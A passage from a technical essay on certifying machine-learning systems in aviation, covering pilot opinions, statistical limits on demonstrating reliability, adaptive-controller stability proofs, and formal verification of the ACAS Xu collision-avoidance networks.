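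The written answers also show how a checklist can make a design look better than it is. One question was whether users trust the AI without trusting it too much, and whether anyone has taught them to recognise its malfunctions. The recorded answer was yes, but according to the justification, the pilots and controllers did not over-trust the assistants because they knew these were prototypes, and nobody had taught them to recognise aberrant behaviour. The answer to the second part should therefore have been no, and the evidence for the first part will no longer apply once the system stops being a prototype. Another question was whether the AI is robust against edge cases, biased data and deliberately corrupted data, which is the right thing to ask, but a design team cannot answer it by discussion.

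### What pilots say, and what their opinions are evidence of

Zhang and colleagues interviewed four male pilots about what might go wrong with AI assistants in the cockpit. On average, the pilots were 55 years old and had 9,230 flying hours. Three were test pilots who had flown fighters, and the fourth was a former airline pilot. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half, by phone or video call, and covered cooperation between crew members, experience with automation and attitudes to AI. The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes, without fixing the themes in advance.

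The pilots were open to AI in principle and worried less about displays and explanations than researchers tend to. They worried most about situations too complicated for the system to handle. An assistant that does not recognize a change of plan keeps producing alerts and suggestions for the old one, and the pilot has to dismiss them when there is least time. One pilot who had tried a research prototype of this kind said he would have thrown a human co-pilot who behaved like it off his flight deck.

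They also described how they monitor current systems. A pilot glances at the hydraulic pressure gauge to see whether it is in the green range, without considering whether 270 bar is a sensible value. Each step of a checklist also has an expected effect, and the pilot notices when it does not follow. Engineers can mark a green range for hydraulic pressure because they know what the pressure should be. But when a trained model recommends an airport, the pilot has nothing comparable to check it against unless he has already thought about the choice himself. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend designs that keep pilots actively engaged, so that they form their own expectations, and want explanations mainly for outputs that differ from what the pilot expected. They add that pilots must be able to bypass or switch off any AI function without effort.

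The researchers are confident that a larger sample would have given similar results, since all four pilots shared the main concern. That is optimistic, because three of the four are test pilots, whose job is to find the point at which a system fails. A 28-year-old airline first officer might well have different worries.

EASA has surveyed a wider group of aviation professionals, and 66.7% of them rejected at least one of the scenarios for using AI that it put to them. The result is good evidence that acceptance depends on the use, but it does not show that two thirds of the profession oppose AI, because rejecting a single scenario was enough to be counted. In a survey with eight scenarios, two thirds of respondents would reject at least one even if only 13% rejected each, assuming the rejections were independent.

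The position of ECA and IFALPA is a different kind of evidence because it is the negotiated view of organisations that represent pilots' interests, including their own safety, pay for data and clear limits on liability. These interests do not make the position wrong. The organisations' most consequential demand is that authorities certify AI to the same standard as any other system, and treat as unsuitable any "black box" whose processing nobody can understand or trace. The effect of this demand depends on how strictly "understand" is interpreted. If it requires a reason for every weight, the demand would keep most neural networks out of safety systems, however well they performed. A looser interpretation would require good records and a useful account of how the system reaches its outputs.

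Opinions like these are good evidence about requirements. The test pilot knew something about missions that the engineers did not and could not have learned from data on aircraft positions. Pilots' opinions also help show whether people will use a system, which matters because a safety device gives no protection when it is switched off. But they are poor evidence about how reliably pilots will catch the system's mistakes. The four pilots reported no difficulty in monitoring automation, and some were irritated by the question. Zhang and colleagues advise caution about those answers because a large body of research has found that people become complacent with automation. Kirwan cites findings that complacency affects experienced users as well as new ones, and that training does not easily correct it. Only measuring what operators do can show how large the effect is with a particular system.

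### When the judgement is wrong

Assessors make mistakes too. Amalberti sat in as a neutral observer while certification teams assessed glass cockpits, and Amalberti and Wilbaux report that the teams, who had little training in human factors, often misclassified what crews did. They tended to ignore errors that the crew corrected at once, even though a slip that nearly every crew makes points to a bad design. They counted sensible, effort-saving departures from procedure as errors. They also overlooked poor coordination between the two pilots where no written procedure covered it. The paper gives no numbers, so it doesn't show how often these mistakes happen.

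Designers make comparable mistakes, which can be hard to see in the data. Suppose two people each check 1,000 image tiles for aircraft. Each marks 20 tiles, but only ten are the same. They agree on 980 tiles, so a report could give a reassuring 98% agreement, yet they agree on only a third of the 30 tiles that either of them marked. If all 30 contain an aircraft and the developer uses one person's labels as the answer key, a network that copies those labels exactly will get a perfect score while missing the aircraft in ten of the 30 tiles.

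Replacing the labellers with a radar or another trained model still requires human judgement, because someone has to choose the replacement and decide how far to trust it. Its mistakes may also be harder to notice. The second labeller is more useful if the developer keeps a record of the disagreements. The 20 disputed tiles probably show small, distant or low-contrast aircraft, so the developer can use them to find where the labels are weak and where the network needs most testing. Similarly, two groups that draw up hazard lists or ODDs separately and then compare results will find some of each other's omissions. They will still miss anything both groups overlooked, and such shared omissions are more likely when the groups have the same training.

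Amalberti and Wilbaux recommend designing cockpits on the assumption that pilots will make errors, with clear feedback so that they notice and recover. They point out that errors even help pilots who get immediate feedback, because expertise develops partly in this way. People who design self-learning software rarely get such feedback. A pilot who selects the wrong mode may see the aircraft respond within seconds, but a labeller who overlooks a distant aircraft in a picture, or an engineer who leaves a condition out of the ODD, sees no immediate effect. Unless the developer arranges for someone to check their work and report back, they may first learn of the error from an aircraft in service.

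## What mathematics can and cannot guarantee

Certification authorities would welcome assurance that depends less on the judgement of the people who choose data, labels and limits, and mathematics can provide some. Engineers can use statistics to calculate an upper limit on a failure rate from failure-free hours, and a limit on a frozen network's error rate from its results on test images. They can also use control theory to prove that an adaptive controller will return an aircraft to its commanded motion. The proofs are sound, but each assumes conditions that a real aircraft may not meet.

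### Failure-free hours

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, however long it has been running. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*λT*). If testers see no failures, they can reject at 95% confidence any rate that would have given such a clean run less than a 5% chance. The boundary is where e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so

*T* = ln(20)/*λ* ≈ 3/*λ*.

For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit for catastrophic failures, *T* is about 3 × 10⁹ hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need some 340,000 years. The less severe grades need much less:

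| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft, flying continuously | 1,000 aircraft, flying continuously |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ (minor) | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

If one failure occurs during the test, the same claim needs about 4.7/*λ* hours instead of 3/*λ*.

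Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for NASA in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a stricter requirement, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, they found that testers should expect to wait 10¹⁰ hours for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. They added that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

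Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how confident an observer should be in a system after watching it work. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees *t*₀ hours without failure should put the probability of a further *t* failure-free hours at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). When *t* equals *t*₀ this is one half, so 1,000 failure-free hours justify only even odds that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free. An observer who starts with a favourable opinion can claim more, but the claim then rests almost entirely on that opinion. Someone who expects a million failure-free hours after a thousand hours of testing must essentially have expected them before the test.

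A good record for the development method might justify such a belief. If a method has produced *n* sufficiently reliable products in *n* attempts, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 11/12 after ten successes. Conventional avionics has decades of service behind it, but a new method for developing neural networks might have only three successes, which would give a probability of 4/5. Even these figures are generous, because they assume the next product is similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

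One way engineers have tried to avoid the long test is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose probability of failure per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. On the fitted trend, the program would meet the requirement after testers removed 23 bugs. But the bugs that remain late in testing rarely cause failures, and at ten inputs per second the last of the 23 alone would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

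Another approach is to install three separately written versions of a program and let them vote. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the probability that two versions fail together in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence it could be as high as about 10⁻². They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Networks trained on the same photographs probably have the same weakness, since a distant white aircraft in haze is hard for all of them.

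Testing faster than real time helps only when a system receives few inputs. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that makes one decision a month, each testable in a tenth of a second, would take 16 days to test. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second. Someone also has to determine whether each output was right.

Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommended designing the surrounding system so that no complex program needs a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹. They cited guidance for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from a separate safety mechanism.

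### What a change does to the evidence

The hours in a test record apply only to the version that was tested. When engineers correct a fault, the new version has no test hours, and its makers need a reason to think it is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the harm from a bad correction is "unbounded", because it may introduce a fault much more serious than the one it removes.

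Even a small doubt about a correction can outweigh a long record of failure-free operation. Suppose engineers think there is a 0.1% chance that a correction introduced a fault causing one failure every 10,000 hours. That possibility alone contributes an expected 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, a hundred times the limit for catastrophic failures. Failure-free hours on the old version cannot reduce this figure because the old version did not contain the fault.

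A change of use weakens the record too, because the rate depends on how often the software meets the inputs that defeat it.

Later statisticians have found ways to reuse old evidence. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the new version is at least as reliable as the old. The method then reports the least favourable result from all the prior opinions consistent with those beliefs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes its use for a system that replaces an older one or moves to a new environment. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future. These methods make the assessor's beliefs explicit, but the assessor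 still has to justify them.

A learning system changes in service without anyone issuing a new version. If an adaptive controller resets its gains before every flight, testers can treat each flight as a new trial of the same system and count flights instead of hours. If it keeps what it has learned, the controller at hour 5,000 differs from the one at hour 50. Two aircraft with different histories also carry different controllers, so testers cannot simply add up the fleet's hours. Butler and Finelli note that when the failure probability varies with time, testers have to estimate it separately for each time of interest. They conclude that because the problem is already intractable for a constant failure rate, it will remain so for a changing one.

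### Test images and the error rate of a frozen network

A frozen network avoids the problem of self-modification, and its testers can count images instead of hours. Let *p* be the network's true error rate, meaning the probability that it gets an image from its conditions of use wrong. Nobody knows *p*, but testers can run the network on *n* labelled images and measure the fraction *p̂* that it gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, limits the chance that this fraction is misleading:

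P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nε*²).

To prove the bound, let *X* be 1 if the network gets an image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. For any positive number *s*, the chance that *p̂* exceeds *p* by *ε* or more is at most e^(−*snε*) multiplied by the *n*th power of the average of e^(*s*(*X* − *p*)). Hoeffding showed that this average is at most e^(*s*²/8) when *X* lies between 0 and 1. Choosing *s* = 4*ε* minimizes the resulting bound, giving e^(−2*nε*²). Doubling this covers the case where *p̂* falls below *p* by *ε* or more.

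If the testers accept a probability *δ* of being misled, they set the right-hand side equal to *δ* and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(2/*δ*)/(2*ε*²).

Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point (*ε* = 0.01) with 95% confidence (*δ* = 0.05) requires about 18,400 images. Estimating it to within 0.0001 requires about 184 million, because a hundred times the precision requires ten thousand times as many images. The number of network parameters does not appear in the formula, so the result applies equally to a network with a thousand weights and one with a billion.

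The formula overstates the number of images needed when errors are very rare. If the network makes no mistakes, the reasoning used for failure-free hours applies, and 30,000 images are enough to show an error rate below 0.0001. But the network's true error rate must be well below that limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A network with a true rate of half the limit would get through 30,000 images without a mistake only about one time in five.

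An error rate of 0.0001 per image is also high by aviation standards. At one decision per second, it means an error about every three hours. The tracking software may remove many of these errors, but the image test does not measure how many.

#### Independence and representative data

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent images. A camera that saves one frame a second collects 18,400 frames in about five hours, but consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the five hours contain 40 encounters with other aircraft, and the network tends to get every frame of an encounter right or every frame wrong, the testers have closer to 40 independent results. With 40 results, the inequality gives the miss rate only to within about 21 percentage points.

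The test images must also come from the conditions of use, in the same proportions as in service. Suppose a detector errs on 0.5% of ordinary images and 30% of those showing an aircraft against a hillside. If hillside images make up 1% of the test set, the measured error rate will be about 0.8%. If they make up 20% of the images in service, the true rate will be 6.4%. Adding test images in the same proportions as before would make the 0.8% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 6.4%.

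If a team tests many networks on the same images and keeps the best, some of that network's apparent quality will be luck. Cima and colleagues warn that a team must control such comparisons carefully or lose the guarantee. For *k* networks chosen in advance, replacing *δ* with *δ*/*k* restores the guarantee, so testing 1,000 networks takes about 53,000 images instead of the 18,400 needed for one. A team that looks at the mistakes and adjusts the network needs new images for the next test, because this correction does not cover retesting on the same ones.

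#### Guarantees from the training data

Labelled test images are expensive, so researchers would like to get a guarantee from the training images instead. But training selects a network because it fits those images, so a bound has to allow for every network that training could have selected. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2^(32,000,000) possible settings. With that number as *k*, the bound requires about 110 billion images for a precision of one percentage point. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, likewise concludes that such guarantees may require trillions of examples, even though networks often do well with far fewer.

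A better-known approach replaces the count of settings with the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. A University of Washington lecture from autumn 2025 explains that for networks with more parameters than data, the resulting bound on the error rate is far above 1, and therefore vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 1. The lecture also notes that a network can memorise images with random labels, and that its VC dimension is the same as when it learns the true labels, so a bound that depends only on the VC dimension and the amount of data is the same in both cases.

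### The EASA and Daedalean study, and later work

EASA and Daedalean jointly studied generalisation, among other topics, between July 2019 and March 2020, using a camera-based landing guidance system as their example. Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), a reprint of the press release, reports that the study outlined how to set failure tolerances and dataset sizes for different safety levels. It concluded that the analyses "show the feasibility of guaranteeing safety for neural networks" at appropriate levels of criticality. In the same release, Daedalean's head of machine learning said that full certification would need more work.

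EASA was more reserved in its own notice, calling the study a first major step that rested on certain assumptions and one use case. The claim of feasibility is reasonable if it means that a measured error rate with a stated margin can be one input to a safety assessment. Cima and colleagues recall that the study combined such guarantees with filtering and with monitoring during operation. It did not remove the need for representative data. Daedalean also had a commercial interest in a favourable answer.

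The follow-up study by Cima and colleagues examined two ways a guarantee can be lost after the test. Engineers usually convert a trained network to run on the aircraft's computer. This may change its answers, so they must show that the converted network still performs as measured. The pictures received in flight must also fit the distribution that the developers identified from the requirements, and software on the aircraft has to check this.

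Representative data remains difficult to obtain. According to slides from EASA's later research project on approving machine learning, developers often do not address the completeness and representativeness of their data, and few tools exist for either.

The mathematics of bounds has advanced more. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) proposed that a useful bound should shrink with more data as the true error does, distinguish between architectures and training algorithms, and come reasonably close to the true error. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) obtains non-vacuous bounds through a surrogate, a second model that is easier to certify. The original network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so if the surrogate errs on at most 4% of images and they disagree on at most 3%, the original errs on at most 7%.

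Measuring disagreement requires no labels, which could suit aviation, where recording a flight is much cheaper than labelling it. However, the experiments used networks such as ResNet18 and GPT-2 on standard image collections and product reviews. A developer would still need unlabelled images that resemble those encountered in service. A limit of a few per cent would also be much too loose for most safety functions.

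### Stability of an adaptive controller

For an adaptive controller, engineers want to know whether the aircraft will settle after a disturbance while the gains are still changing. A model with one variable is enough to show how the proof works and how it fails. Let *x* be the aircraft's departure from the commanded roll rate, *x*′ the speed at which *x* changes, and *u* the controller's action:

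*x*′ = *ax* + *u*.

The number *a* describes how the aircraft behaves when left alone. If *a* is positive, a small departure grows. Damage has changed *a*, and the controller does not know its value. It applies

*u* = −(*k* + *h*)*x*, with *h*′ = *gx*²,

where *k* is a fixed positive gain, *h* an extra gain that the controller learns, and *g* a positive number that sets the speed of learning. While the aircraft is off its command, *h* rises and the controller pushes back harder.

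The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov devised the standard way to prove that such a system settles. One finds a quantity, rather like stored energy, that is never negative and never increases. Here it is

*V* = *x*²/2 + (*h* − *a*)²/(2*g*).

Its rate of change is

*V*′ = *xx*′ + (*h* − *a*)*h*′/*g* = (*a* − *k* − *h*)*x*² + (*h* − *a*)*x*² = −*kx*².

The unknown *a* cancels out. Since *V* never rises, *x* and *h* stay within limits set by the starting conditions. Since *V* cannot drop below zero, the sum of *kx*² over all time cannot exceed the starting value of *V*. If *x* kept moving away from zero by at least some fixed amount, the sum would eventually exceed that value unless each departure was shorter than the last, and *x* cannot change fast enough for the departures to keep shrinking that way. So *x* goes to zero, whatever the value of *a*.

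The result is impressive, but it guarantees less than a pilot might want. With *a* = 2, *k* = 1, *g* = 1 and a starting departure of 1, *x* first grows to 1.4 and then dies away. With *a* = 10, it grows to about 9 before dying away, by which time a real aircraft might have broken up. A controller for a damaged aircraft may also have only a few seconds to learn, and Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues point out in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that no general method guarantees that learning will finish within a given time without assumptions about the starting conditions and the aircraft's dynamics.

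The controller also does not learn what *a* is. In the case with *a* = 2, *h* settles at 2.4 if the initial departure is 1 and at 4.2 if it is 3. Two aircraft with identical damage can therefore end up with different gains, and the proof holds for both.

#### When a disturbance never stops

Now add a small constant push *d*, such as a slight imbalance of fuel between the wings:

*x*′ = *ax* + *u* + *d*.

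*h* grows without limit, which engineers call parameter drift. Suppose instead that *h* levelled off at some value *H*. If *k* + *H* is greater than *a*, the departure settles at *d*/(*k* + *H* − *a*). This is not zero, so *h*′ = *gx*² is not zero either, and *h* keeps rising past *H*. If *k* + *H* is not greater than *a*, the departure grows and *h* rises faster still. Both cases contradict the assumption that *h* levelled off. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, lists parameter drift among the reasons adaptive control is inherently not robust.

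The drift is hard to notice because performance seems to improve. Once the gain *h* is large, the departure *x* is roughly *d*/*h*, so it shrinks as *h* grows. With *a* = 2 and *k*, *g* and *d* all equal to 1, *h* is about 15 after 1,000 seconds and *x* is only 0.07.

A very large gain does no harm in the equations, but a real control surface takes time to move, and a controller that applies a high gain to outdated information overcorrects. If the delay is a tenth of a second, this aircraft becomes unstable once the total gain *k* + *h* passes about 14.5. The drifting controller reaches that gain in roughly eleven minutes. The aircraft then begins to oscillate, which increases *x*², so *h* rises faster and makes the oscillation worse.

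#### The bound on the gain

Designers therefore cap *h*. Nguyen describes projection, which keeps the learned parameters within preset limits, and modifications that add damping to the learning. He notes that both make the controller more robust but less accurate at following commands.

Suppose the designer caps *h* at 6, for a total gain of 7. This is less than half the gain at which the delay causes instability, so the drift is harmless. But the departure now settles at 1/(7 − 2) = 0.2 instead of tending to zero. If worse damage raises *a* to 8, a total gain of 7 cannot hold the aircraft. Raising the cap to 8, for a total gain of 9, could hold it but would leave less margin for a slower actuator.

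The equations show the consequences of each choice, but someone still has to decide what damage the controller must handle, how slow the actuators might become and how large a steady error is acceptable. Standard Lyapunov theory also cannot predict how close a system is to instability, as Nguyen points out.

If engineers can put an upper limit on *a* in advance, they may not need a learning controller. A fixed gain of 6, for example, keeps this simple aircraft stable if *a* never exceeds 5. Jacklin and colleagues make a similar point about gain scheduling, in which the computer selects from gains worked out beforehand for different flight conditions. Gain scheduling avoids many of the problems of learning, but may not work well in conditions nobody anticipated.

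### The cost of a doubtful assumption

A constant failure rate, independent and representative images, and an aircraft without delays or steady pushes are all assumptions made before the calculation begins. Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating the possibility that an assumption is false as part of the risk. If *A* is the event that all the assumptions hold, then

P(failure) ≤ P(failure and *A*) + P(not *A*).

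The last term counts every breach of the assumptions as a failure, which is pessimistic but safe. Suppose a proof shows that a controller cannot fail while *A* holds, and its assessors are 99% sure that *A* holds. Without further evidence about what happens when *A* is false, they can claim only that the probability of failure is at most 1%. They might lower this figure by measuring the actuator delay, but not by proving a better theorem.

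Some assumptions are much easier to check than others. Engineers can measure a delay on the ground, and software on the aircraft can report that *h* has reached its maximum. A developer can keep records showing that nobody tuned a network on its test images. But checking that the test images include every condition that matters is much harder.

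## Proof, simulation and run-time limits on trained networks

Engineers can sometimes cover the inputs that testing misses by proving a statement about every input in a given range. The proof holds regardless of how often each input occurs in service. But someone must specify exactly which inputs and outputs the statement covers, and a computer must be able to finish the calculation.

### How a solver proves a property

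Engineers state a property by specifying a range of inputs and the outputs that the network must never produce for them. A program called a solver then looks for an input in the range that leads to a forbidden output. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample, and engineers can run the network on it to confirm the failure. If it shows that none exists, the property holds throughout the range. If it runs out of time before doing either, engineers still don't know whether the property holds.

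A network small enough to work through by hand shows why this is difficult. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Take an input *x* between −1 and 1, two units *p* and *q*, and an output *y*:

*p* = max(0, *x*), *q* = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *p* + *q*.

Suppose *y* must never exceed 1.5. The check that needs the least computation, known as interval bounds, carries ranges through the network. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, *p* and *q* each lie between 0 and 1. Adding their ranges puts *y* between 0 and 2, which does not prove the property. The property is still true, because *y* is the absolute value of *x* and never exceeds 1. The calculated range is too wide because the method treats *p* and *q* as unrelated and so allows both to be 1 at once, although *p* reaches 1 only when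 *x* is 1 and *q* only when *x* is −1.

Splitting the inputs at zero solves the problem. When *x* is negative, *p* is 0, and when *x* is positive, *q* is 0. In both cases *y* is at most 1, which proves the property.

The error can grow in deeper networks. If a third unit computes max(0, *y* − 1) and the next layer multiplies the result by 10, the true value is always zero, but interval bounds without the split allow any value up to 10.

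*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver that avoids splitting for as long as it can. The solver extends simplex, a standard method for solving linear equations and inequalities, by letting values break the ReLU rule temporarily and then repairing them. The paper's example tests whether *y* can lie between 0.5 and 1 in the same small network when *x* lies between 0 and 1. The solver starts with every value at zero. This makes *y* too small, so it raises *y* to 0.5, and then raises *p* to 0.5 to match. Because *p* can be 0.5 only if *x* is, it raises *x* to 0.5 too. The sum entering *q* is now −0.5, so *q* stays at zero. Every rule now holds, and the solver has found an answer, *x* = 0.5, without splitting.

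When repairs fail, the solver must check two cases separately, one where a unit passes on its sum and one where it gives zero. A network with 300 units could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network, and most experts doubt that one exists. In practice, they often had to split on only about a tenth of the units, because the narrower ranges then settled which case applied to the rest.

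### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the member of the ACAS X family for unmanned aircraft, issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advisory depends on the distance, bearing and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The precalculated table for an early version takes up more than 2 GB, while the 45 networks that researchers trained to replace it total less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 units and handles one combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation.

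Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these prototype networks, including the following:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the right side of a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41; 4 ran out of time |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 |
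| With an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
| With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |

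The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. On eight easier questions, the best general-purpose solver answered three within four hours each, while Reluplex answered all eight.

The 35 counterexamples in the second row did not lead to 35 repairs. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable. The solver had checked the requirement correctly, but the requirement was wrong, and only people who knew the system's purpose could decide that.

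The proofs could also be wrong because the solver used floating-point arithmetic, which is fast but rounds each result. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of these properties concerns a single advisory. In flight, the system issues an advisory, the aircraft turns, the geometry changes, and a second later the system issues another. A series of individually reasonable advisories can still end in a collision. To rule this out, engineers have to analyse the networks and the aircraft's motion together, a method called closed-loop verification.

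Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched for routes to a collision by working backwards. They divided all the states in which two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally, with no vertical separation, into about 1.3 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and checked whether the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the collision. They repeated this step until no earlier position was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is inactive. A chain that reached this distance was a complete route from a normal start to a collision.

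To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. They then replayed any collision on the original networks without rounding. They also assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

Even so, they usually found real collisions in under a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it when the system ordered a turn back into it. In another, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder was crossing directly behind the aircraft, and the number representing its bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause.

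Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft carrying it flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (592 to 711 knots). *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standards for ACAS X limit ground speed to 600 knots. Nearly all of the proved range is above that limit. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft meeting head-on at such speeds can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than a second. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe with the two aircraft's speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. That proof took about a minute and used the same once-a-second check.

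#### What simulation missed

The designers of the networks had already simulated 1.5 million encounters. Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size under their own ideal assumptions, choosing starting conditions at random from the whole operating range. When the aircraft were at the same height, there were 17 collisions per batch on average. When they were also approaching each other vertically, a hundred batches produced about seven collisions in total, so at least 93 batches had none. A team that ran one such batch would probably have concluded that there was nothing to find. By the calculation used for failure-free hours, a batch with no collisions would let the team correctly claim a rate of no more than two per million encounters, but the team would still not know that collisions could happen.

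The simulations also missed whole regions. In the same-height collisions they found, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. None of these counts is a collision rate for real traffic, because real aircraft do not fly at random speeds and headings.

Designers usually judge a collision avoidance system by comparing how many near-collisions occur with and without it. A system can do well on this measure and still cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened, for example by turning the aircraft back into an intruder's path.

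### The state of the method in 2025 and 2026

In their review, Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of verification tools for collision avoidance, which found that no tool was both complete (always able to reach an answer) and able to handle large problems. They add that researchers have proved selected properties of these networks, but not that a network agrees with its table everywhere.

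Networks that process pictures are even harder to verify. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the 2017 approach to convolutional networks, the type in Daedalean's aircraft detector. But a faster solver does not help engineers write the property they want to prove. They can easily express "an intruder close by and straight ahead" as ranges of distance and bearing, but one colour tile from the detector's camera contains 786,432 numbers, and nobody can list the combinations that show an aircraft. Engineers can instead take one labelled picture and prove that no small change to its pixels alters the network's answer. This proof covers slight camera noise, but not a bank of haze that changes most of the picture.

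A proof about the trained network must also hold for the version installed on the aircraft, which may run on different hardware and store numbers with fewer digits. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose setting aside part of the permitted error for this conversion. If the requirement allows an error of 0.10 and the trained network's largest error is 0.08, the installed version may differ from the trained network by up to 0.02. They report that converted networks can keep the required properties even at reduced precision, but they compare the two versions on a set of samples. This is enough to preserve a measured result, but a proof about a whole range of inputs would need a limit on the difference throughout that range.

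### Safety nets

If a network will never be perfect, engineers can list its mistakes and correct them in advance. Christensen and colleagues do this by pairing the network with a table of exceptions, which together they call a safety net. They train the network to reproduce a complete table of correct advisories, then run it on every entry and store each one it gets wrong. In flight, the software first looks for the current situation among the stored exceptions and uses the stored advisory if it finds one. Otherwise, it uses the network's advisory.

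They tested this on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems that advise horizontal and vertical manoeuvres. They trained and tested on the same data, which is sensible here because the network only has to memorise a finite table, though it would normally be a serious mistake.

| | HCAS (horizontal) | VCAS (vertical) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
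| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems answered in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and they need to answer only about once a second. Christensen and colleagues describe the result as 100% correct over the whole table. The design guarantees this, since a worse network would reach the same figure with a longer list of exceptions.

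The guarantee covers only the table entries, and the software rounds each real situation to the nearest one. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, which are 9 degrees apart if they are evenly spaced, so rounding can shift the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 20,000 feet, that shift moves the intruder's calculated position sideways by almost 1,600 feet. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net whose builders proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time variable. "Correct" also means only that the advisory matches the table, so the safety net will reproduce any advice in the table that leads to a collision.

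The savings in memory are less impressive than they look. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with a table of at least 4 GiB, but that table covers a much fuller version of ACAS X. In HCAS, for instance, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A plain table with one byte for each HCAS entry would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. For VCAS it would take 35 MiB instead of 223. (They estimate that better storage could reduce the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB.)

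Compression could matter much more at full scale, where Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of ACAS Xu has on the order of a billion states. But nobody knows how many exceptions a network would need at that scale, and they warn against treating the sizes they report as estimates for a certified system. The method also requires a complete table of correct answers, which does not exist for a camera-based detector.

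### Measuring coverage of an ODD

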